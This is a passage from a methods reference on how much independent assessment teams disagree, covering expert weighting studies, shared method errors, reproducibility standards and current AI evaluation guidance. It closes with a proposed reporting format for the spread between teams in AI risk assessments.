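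Clemen held back one question at a time and found that performance weights beat equal weights in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Cooke objected that this test is biased. Suppose one expert says a coin lands heads 80% of the time, another says 20%, and ten tosses give five heads and five tails. The experts get equal weight, and their combined forecast correctly gives heads a 50% chance. If the researcher holds back one of the tails, the first expert gets four times the weight of the second, and the combined forecast gives tails only a 32% chance. Whichever toss the researcher holds back, the weights favour the expert who thought its result less likely. The bias is real, but this example probably exaggerates it because the two experts have exactly opposite views.

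Lin and Cheng repeated the test on more of the older studies and found a significant advantage for performance weights with 28 studies but not with 40. Colson and Cooke point out that some of Lin and Cheng's values differ greatly from those published earlier for the same data. The code Colson and Cooke used, which came from a third group, had also contained errors until someone checked it against the standard software. Teams that study how to combine disagreeing experts evidently get different results from each other too.

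Colson and Cooke examined 33 studies from 2006 to 2015, with 4 to 21 experts each. They set performance weights using 80% of the seed questions, tested them on the other 20%, and averaged the results over every such split. Performance weights did better than equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, the probability of a result at least this lopsided would be about 0.001.

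"Better" here means a higher product of calibration and information on the held-back questions. Performance weights had about 75% of the equal-weight calibration score but twice the information score. A regulator who mainly fears missing a disaster might prefer equal weights for their better calibration.

A short test also favours narrow ranges. With ten seed questions, only two are left for testing. Calibration scores on two questions can differ by a factor of 31 at most, whereas experts' scores on ten typically differ by a factor of about 10,000 within a panel. A short test therefore penalises overconfidence only slightly, but rewards narrow ranges as much as a longer test would. Colson and Cooke reply that a short test weakens both calibration scores equally. But if both scores matter less, the information score decides more of the comparison. When only 20–40% of the questions set the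 weights and the rest tested them, performance weights won in 19 or 20 of the 33 studies, which is not statistically significant. That comparison is unfair to performance weights, however, because a handful of questions is too few to identify the good experts. Cooke (2008) notes that even with ten questions, removing one commonly changes the combination's calibration score by a factor of two or three.

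A measure that the model doesn't optimise provides some support. In an analysis of older studies, the middle estimate from performance weights was closer to the truth than the equal-weight one in 74% of predictions. The evidence as a whole suggests that performance weights usually help modestly, but in one of the 33 studies they scored less than half as well as equal weights. Neither the number of experts nor the number of seed questions predicted how well the weights would do. The best predictor was how well calibrated the best expert was, which makes sense because the panel needs at least one good expert for the weights to favour.

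### Questions with known answers for AI risk

Cooke and Goossens require seed questions to come from the experts' own field, because doing well on general-knowledge questions doesn't predict doing well on professional ones. Nobody has a record of AI catastrophes to ask about, but this isn't fatal. Toxicologists can't measure lethal doses in people either, and they use measurements from other species. For AI misuse, the organisers might ask:

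- What share of 50 private hacking tasks will a new model solve with a tenfold larger token budget?
- In a finished but unpublished trial, how much more often did beginners complete a laboratory task with the model than without it?
- How many of 200 attempts to get around a model's safeguards succeeded in a test whose results are still sealed?
- How many ransomware victims will criminals list on their websites next quarter?

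The first question tests knowledge of models, and the last tests knowledge of criminals. An expert could easily be good at one and poor at the other, so a panel that has to judge a whole attack needs both kinds of knowledge. The questions should also concern recent models, because an expert who always expects slow progress would have done well on questions from a slow year but might be badly wrong in a fast one.

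None of this shows that someone who predicts ordinary cyberattacks well can also predict an unprecedented one. The organisers have to judge whether the seed questions are close enough to the real one. Cooke and Goossens ask whether an expert whose confident answers to the seed questions were far off should have as much influence as one who was informative and accurate. Organisers who would say yes because they consider the seed questions irrelevant shouldn't use the weights.

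### How the spread can fall while the error stays

Teams that use the same method share its errors. Suppose each method is typically off by 3 points in either direction, and each team typically adds an error of 1 point of its own. If these errors are independent, the square of a team's typical total error is the sum of their squares.

| | Spread between teams (standard deviation) | Typical error of one team | Typical error of five teams' average |
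|---|---|---|---|
| Every team uses a different method | 3.2 | 3.2 | 1.4 |
| Every team uses the same method | 1.0 | 3.2 | 3.0 |

When all five teams use the same method instead of five different ones, the spread of their results falls by two-thirds, but each team's error is as large as before. The error in the five-team average is about twice as large, because the method's error no longer cancels out. Someone who saw only the results would trust those from the shared method more, because they agree more closely.

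In the simulator studies, many teams made the same error of underestimating the chance of failure on the hardest actions. The IDHEAS test shows how guidance can cause a shared error. For two of the actions, the crew could reasonably follow more than one procedure, and some routes made success less likely. The guidance didn't cover this, and every team analysed only one route. Liao and colleagues also warn that the method treats carrying out a response as a single block, which could lead analysts to overlook the thinking involved and so underestimate the chance of failure.

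Nor could the test show that the teams' estimates were accurate, because the simulator study had too few crews to check them.

Shared inputs can also lead teams to agree on a wrong answer. Cooper and Franklin's analysts all assumed that the portable equipment was robust and simple to operate. Cooper and Franklin caution that plants had recently had trouble starting and running some of it, and that the results would change if the assumption were wrong. All the estimates would then be wrong, however closely they agreed. BEMUSE's common list of uncertain inputs created a similar risk for teams that treated it as complete.

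### Standard or varied methods?

The case for a standard method is strongest when a decision depends on comparing models. If a regulator wants to know which of two models is more dangerous, an error that raises both scores equally doesn't change which one ranks higher, but using a different method for each could reverse the order. Standard methods also make mistakes easier to find, since any other team can rerun the work. They also make it harder for a developer to try several analyses and publish the most convenient one, provided the method was fixed before anyone saw the results.

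Standard methods suit a client who can afford only one assessment. In the example above, a single team's error was the same with or without a standard method, but a standards body would presumably choose a better method than average. If that method had a typical error of 2 points instead of 3, the team's error would fall from 3.2 to 2.2.

Varied methods are most useful when someone commissions several assessments and compares them, because the teams' errors can cancel out and one team may find a hazard that the others' method would not reveal. This matters most for new kinds of risk, where nobody yet knows what a standard method should include.

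Methods with different names can still share errors, however. Cooper and Franklin note that, with a few exceptions, the probabilities in older human-error methods come directly or indirectly from THERP, the set of tables that the 1980s teams used. AI testers could also make the same errors as each other if they built separate scaffolds but scored every transcript with the same judge model.

One compromise is to standardize the inputs and definitions but not the methods. All teams would test the same version of the model with the same safeguard settings, and define "success" and "serious harm" the same way. Each team would choose which attack routes to examine, how to elicit the model's abilities and how to estimate risk from the scores. This would remove unwanted differences in setup and definitions while keeping the informative differences that come from the teams' methods.

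When teams work from fixed inputs, at least one team should have the job of challenging those inputs, since otherwise an error in them will affect every result. Each team should also run one small standard test alongside its own tests, so that the organisers can tell a broken set-up from a different opinion. If two teams get the same result on the standard test but still disagree about the risk, their disagreement is probably worth examining.

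## How should an AI assessment report the spread between teams?

Readers of an AI assessment need a figure for the spread between teams, as well as the usual error bar, to judge whether another team would have reached the same verdict. Testing laboratories already have a standard way to measure the spread between teams.

### Repeatability and reproducibility

The international standard ISO 5725 separates two kinds of precision. Repeatability is how closely results agree when one laboratory repeats a test on the same material, with the same staff and equipment, within a short time. Reproducibility is how closely they agree when different laboratories apply the same method to the same material. To measure both, several laboratories each test the material at least twice. The organisers then calculate

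reproducibility variance = variance between laboratories + variance within a laboratory

The square root of each variance is a standard deviation. Multiplying it by 2.8 (1.96 × √2) gives a limit that the difference between two results should exceed only about 5% of the time.

The three institutes' scores for Llama on SQuAD 2.0 show how much the two limits can differ. The American and British error bars were 0.3 and 0.4 points, so if either institute repeated its test, its two results should be within about 1 point of each other. The standard deviation between the three institutes was 4.7 points, so the limit for two different institutes is about 13 points.

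The standard assumes that every laboratory follows the same written method. AI testers often choose their own, so the spread between teams also includes differences between methods.

### Guidance for many-analysts studies

*Consensus-based guidance for conducting and reporting multi-analyst studies* (Aczel, Szaszi and colleagues, 2021) sets out ten practices that a panel of 50 experts helped to write. The organisers should justify the number of analysts and state the question without revealing which method or answer they prefer. Analysts shouldn't discuss their work until everyone has submitted a first report, and each should explain how their conclusion follows from their results. The organisers should then publish every analysis that hasn't been withdrawn, and say how many analysts dropped out and why.

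The number of analysts needed depends on the purpose. One extra analyst can be enough to show that a conclusion is fragile. For example, two papers in the journal *Surgery* used the same dataset and reached opposite conclusions about whether putting the appendix in a bag during keyhole removal prevents infections. Measuring how much results vary takes more analysts, and Aczel and colleagues advise choosing the number like any other sample size.

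Agreement from one extra analyst is weaker evidence than agreement among several teams. If 70% of competent teams would reach one verdict and 30% the opposite, two randomly chosen teams would still agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), while five would all agree only 17% of the time.

Agreement between teams is stronger evidence when they could have disagreed in many ways. In 1857, four scholars independently translated an ancient Assyrian inscription that none of them had seen before. Their translations matched almost perfectly, which would have been very unlikely if they had deciphered the language wrongly. Two teams assessing an AI system could easily both report "below the threshold" by luck, so readers also need each team's scores, risk estimates and reasons.

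### What current AI guidance asks for

In January 2026, NIST published a draft of voluntary practices for automated benchmark tests. *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by researchers at Princeton University, describes the draft's two sources of variation, the model's random outputs and the choice of questions. The draft also warns that a statistical analysis may not account for prompt format or the test environment. The Princeton researchers recommend varying both and reporting the effect. This would be useful, but it would show only the variation that one team thinks of.

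NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* recommends stating the statistical model behind a score. The type of model it demonstrates has no term for the assessing team. A statistician could add one, but would need data from several teams to estimate it.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of government institutes, goes further on documentation. Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tells evaluators to record which settings they tried, which they discarded and why they chose the final ones, and to report standard errors or intervals. It also advises checking early results against the developer's published scores and investigating large gaps. This check catches broken set-ups, but it also pulls the evaluators' results towards the developer's, so a team that wants to stay blind should run it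 on a separate test that doesn't count towards its verdict.

Canada's contribution to the network's guidance, ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, recommends confidence intervals for almost every evaluation. These intervals give the range of scores to expect from a different set of similar questions, but they don't account for differences between teams.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI has the most detailed requirements for risk assessments. Developers can follow it or show in another way that they comply with the AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). Its safety chapter, which covers only the most advanced models, requires developers that follow it to estimate the probability and severity of harm, in words or numbers, and to leave a safety margin before judging a risk acceptable (*Code of Practice for GPAI Safety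 Security*, 2025). The margin must account for uncertainty in the assessment, including how accurate similar assessments have been.

The developer also sends the EU's AI Office a report with all relevant test results, any available reports from outside evaluators, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. The AI Office can ask for more, but five samples are too few to reveal most scoring disputes. If two graders disagreed on 20% of transcripts, they would still agree on all five about a third of the time.

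The chapter's rules on risk estimates, safety margins and reports don't require anyone to estimate how far independent teams would differ, and neither does the network's or Canada's guidance. The closest requirement is that evaluations be reproducible, which the network's guidance attributes to an appendix of the EU code. But a test can be reproducible, in that anyone who reruns the code gets the same score, even if most other teams would have written different code.

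### A proposed report

The following proposal is this reference's own. It has five parts:

- Each team lists its main choices and the alternatives it rejected, with reasons. If it tried an alternative, it also gives the score.
- The report gives sampling error and the spread between teams as separate figures, and says where the figure for the spread came from.
- It compares risk estimates on a log scale.
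- A high-stakes verdict, such as a decision to release a model or remove a safeguard, rests on at least two blind assessments.
- The report says how likely another competent team would be to land on the other side of the threshold.

The summary page might look like this for an invented hacking test.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Verdict | Below the threshold of 60% |
| Scores from two blind teams | 52% and 57% |
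| Sampling error (standard error of each score) | 1.5 points |
| Spread between teams (standard deviation, without sampling error) | 5 points, from an earlier exercise with ten teams on similar tests |
| Chance that another competent team would score 60% or more | About 20% |
| Most influential choice | A budget of 10 million tokens per task. Team A rejected 2 million, which gave 44%, because the score was still rising |
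| Who chose and paid the teams | The regulator chose them and the developer paid |

A table this short would also suit the network's aim of making headline findings clear to non-specialists, which UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* describes. The members haven't agreed on how flexible report templates should be, but they could make these few entries compulsory and let the rest of the report vary.

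The log scale matters because risk estimates can differ by large factors. Suppose three teams put the yearly chance of a serious accident at 1 in 10,000, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. On an ordinary scale, the first two look almost identical and the third looks like an outlier. On a log scale, they are evenly spaced, with a standard deviation of a factor of ten. For probabilities close to 1, the log of the odds works better. A team that calls the risk "negligible" should give an upper limit, because zero has no logarithm.

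If each team is equally likely to be right, the plain average of the three probabilities, about 1 in 270, gives a decision-maker the correct expected number of accidents. The middle of the log scale, 1 in 1,000, would then be too low as a combined estimate.

### What three scores can show

The SQuAD scores of 77.5, 73.3 and 82.7 make a useful worked example. Their mean is 77.8 and their standard deviation, s, is 4.7. With k teams, the standard error of the mean is

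s ÷ √k = 4.7 ÷ √3 ≈ 2.7

With many teams, a 95% interval would extend about two standard errors in each direction. Three scores give only a very rough estimate of the true standard deviation, so the correct multiplier, from Student's t distribution, is 4.30. The interval for the average of all competent teams is therefore 77.8 ± 11.7, or about 66 to 90.

The range for a fourth team's score has to be wider, because that team will have its own habits:

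4.30 × s × √(1 + 1/k) = 4.30 × 4.7 × √(4/3) ≈ 23

This gives a range from 54 to 101, but the maximum score is 100. The calculation assumes a bell curve, which has no upper limit, and that assumption fails when the range is so wide. Doing the same calculation with the log of the odds gives a range from 47 to 93. These scores are possible, but the range is still too wide to be much use, mainly because there are only three teams.

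A standard deviation estimated from k teams has a relative standard error of about 1 ÷ √(2(k − 1)). The table shows this error for different numbers of teams, with the 95% ranges that would apply if the estimated standard deviation were 4.7 each time.

| Teams | Relative error of the standard deviation | Range for the average team | Range for one more team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 71% | ±42 points | ±73 points |
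| 3 | 50% | ±11.7 | ±23 |
| 6 | 32% | ±4.9 | ±13 |
| 10 | 24% | ±3.4 | ±11 |

Going from three teams to six helps far more than going from six to ten. Even with an unlimited number of teams, the range for one more team would still be about ±9 points, because the teams really differ. Reducing the relative error of the standard deviation to 10% would take about 51 teams.

Two teams are too few to measure the spread usefully. The two blind assessments in the proposal are meant to expose a disagreement, and the figure for the spread has to come from a larger exercise. *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, published in *Nature*, similarly warns that even five analyses of a dataset may not capture the full range.

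### The chance of the opposite verdict

The same calculation also gives the chance that another team's score would cross a threshold. The assessor divides the distance from the mean to the threshold by s × √(1 + 1/k), then looks up the result in a t table with k − 1 degrees of freedom. If SQuAD had a threshold of 80, the distance would be 2.2 points and the result would be 0.40. A fourth team would then have about a 36% chance of scoring above the threshold, even though the average of the first three is below it. With a threshold of 90, the chance would be about 8%.

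In the invented hacking test, the two teams average 54.5%, which is 5.5 points below the threshold. Combining the 5-point spread between teams with the 1.5-point sampling error gives a standard deviation of 5.2 points for a single team's score. A third team would then have about a 20% chance of reaching 60%. That estimate would be about 1 in 700 if it included only sampling error.

A regulator could use this figure to set the safety margin that the EU code requires. The two teams' average would have to be 8 or 9 points below the threshold to lower the chance of an opposite verdict to 10%. Whether 10% is low enough depends on how bad a wrong release would be.

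The percentage says how often another team would disagree, not how often the verdict is wrong, since all the teams could share an error.

### A full exercise

A larger exercise would measure the spread. Ten teams could assess the same six AI systems, with two teams using each of five methods. At least some of the systems should be close to a threshold, because the spread affects decisions only for those systems.

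The organisers could also submit one of the systems a second time under a different name. If a team gives the two copies different scores, the difference comes from sampling error and the team's own inconsistency. The organisers could also include a system with a weakness they have deliberately built in, and see which teams find it. The organisers of the 1980s human-error exercise couldn't do this because they didn't know the true answers.

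The work would go in this order:

1. In the blind round, each team chooses its hazards and tests, runs them, estimates the risk and gives a verdict. It submits everything before it sees another team's work.
2. All the teams score the same set of transcripts, and then estimate the risk from the same set of scores. This shows how much of the disagreement comes from scoring and how much from the risk model.
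3. In the open round, the teams share code and logs and may change their answers, with a written reason for each change.
4. The organisers publish the answers from both rounds.

If the exercise uses existing benchmarks, the organisers should decide which questions count towards the final score. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests tuning a test on 70–80% of the questions and reporting the result on the remaining 20–30%. If each team made its own split, some of the spread would come from differences between the questions.

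The joint exercises so far have had aims other than measuring disagreement between teams. In Seah and colleagues' 2025 tests of leaks and fraud, Singapore ran the main tests, and the human raters in each country could see the judge models' marks before giving their own. This made it easier to study the judge models' mistakes, but the results can't show how much the countries would have differed if each had worked alone.

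*AI Cartography* (2026) offers a possible template for the analysis. It splits the variance in leaderboard scores among the model's architecture, the benchmark, the contributor who submitted the result, the way the model was tuned and deployed, and the interactions between these factors. An exercise could do the same with teams in place of contributors. It would also have better data than a leaderboard, because every team would test every system, whereas leaderboard contributors choose what to submit.

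Even this exercise would leave a lot of uncertainty about how much teams using the same method differ in their general strictness. Five pairs of teams provide only five degrees of freedom for estimating this, so the true standard deviation could be anywhere from about 0.6 to 2.5 times the estimate. Assessing six systems doesn't narrow that range much, although it does show whether teams disagree more about some systems than others. A sponsor who cares more about differences between teams than between methods could use fewer methods and assign more teams to each.

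### Cost

A second assessment could double the cost, but it often reduces uncertainty more than enlarging the first one. Suppose one team's score has a sampling error of 2 points and the spread between teams is 5 points. If that score is used to estimate what the average team would find, its total uncertainty is √(2² + 5²) ≈ 5.4 points. Running four times as many questions would reduce it only to 5.1. Splitting the original number of questions between two teams and averaging their scores would reduce it to 4.1. This leaves out the cost of setting up a second team, which can be large for agent tests.

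Not every assessment needs a second team. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises advice from the French institute to start with the decision the work will inform, and to run light tests before deciding whether to go deeper. A second team probably won't change the verdict if the first team's score is 30 points below the threshold, but it is worth paying for if the score is 5 points below. UK AISI has also released optstop, a tool that stops running tests once the estimates are precise enough, and the savings could go towards another team.

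Some second results may take little extra work. For example, British and American institutes have jointly assessed the hacking ability of Kimi K3. In such collaborations, each institute could record its own result before they combine their work. AI agents could also recalculate scores from the logs, although they can't replace a blind human team.

### Secrecy

An assessment can safely publish the spread between teams even if publishing the questions would be unsafe, because knowing that teams differ by 5 points doesn't help anyone make a weapon. Each extra team does add some risk of a leak. Developers may not want to give several outside teams access to an unreleased model, and nobody wants dangerous biology questions to circulate widely.

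ISED recommends different levels of disclosure for the public, for trusted bodies such as governments, and for developers. For example, the public could see the summary page, a regulator could see every choice and transcript, and the developer could see the weaknesses it needs to fix. Aczel and colleagues describe another option for confidential data, in which analysts write their code on a simulated dataset and the organisers run it on the real one. This would work for recalculating scores from test logs but not for judging transcripts, which someone has to read.

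Teams could also write their own private questions. Fewer people would then see each set, and models would be less likely to have trained on it. NIST has started a programme that tests models on data withheld from them, initially for models that handle images as well as text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*. But differences between the private sets would add to the spread, so the teams would also need a small set of questions in common.

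### Models that change within weeks

The developer may release a new version before both teams have finished. The teams can work at the same time, so a second assessment need not add any time. The developer has to keep the tested version available until the open round is over, because otherwise nobody can tell whether a disagreement came from the teams or from an update.

A ten-team exercise is too slow to repeat for every model, so assessors can reuse its figure for the spread on later models, but only for a while. The choice of token budget, for instance, has mattered more for newer models than for older ones, so an old figure could be too low. Organisers could repeat part of the exercise with a current model every year to check whether the spread has grown.

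If the developer can't delay a release, the second assessment could follow soon afterwards. The EU code already requires developers to give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to released models in most cases, including the version with the fewest safeguards. But if the model's weights are downloadable, a warning after release is much less useful because the developer can't recall copies that people have already downloaded.

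### Choosing the most lenient assessor

Publishing the spread could show developers how much they might gain by hiring several teams and choosing among their scores. If five teams assess a model and the spread is 5 points, the lowest score will be about 6 points below the mean on average. A developer that published only that score could get under a threshold even if every team worked honestly.

ISED asks evaluators to disclose their relationship with the developer. This is worth doing, but it wouldn't reveal that four other teams had been stricter. The EU code asks developers to pass on any available reports from outside evaluators, subject to confidentiality agreements. A developer might try to use such an agreement to withhold an unwelcome report.

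A better remedy is to register every assessment with the regulator before it starts and to report all the results, including those of teams that dropped out. The regulator, or a lottery among qualified teams, should choose who does the work. The developer can still pay, as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result and the developer can't decide whether to hire the same team again. Teams may still become lenient if they hope for other work from the developer, so the regulator should occasionally give them a system with a known weakness and stop using teams that repeatedly miss such weaknesses.
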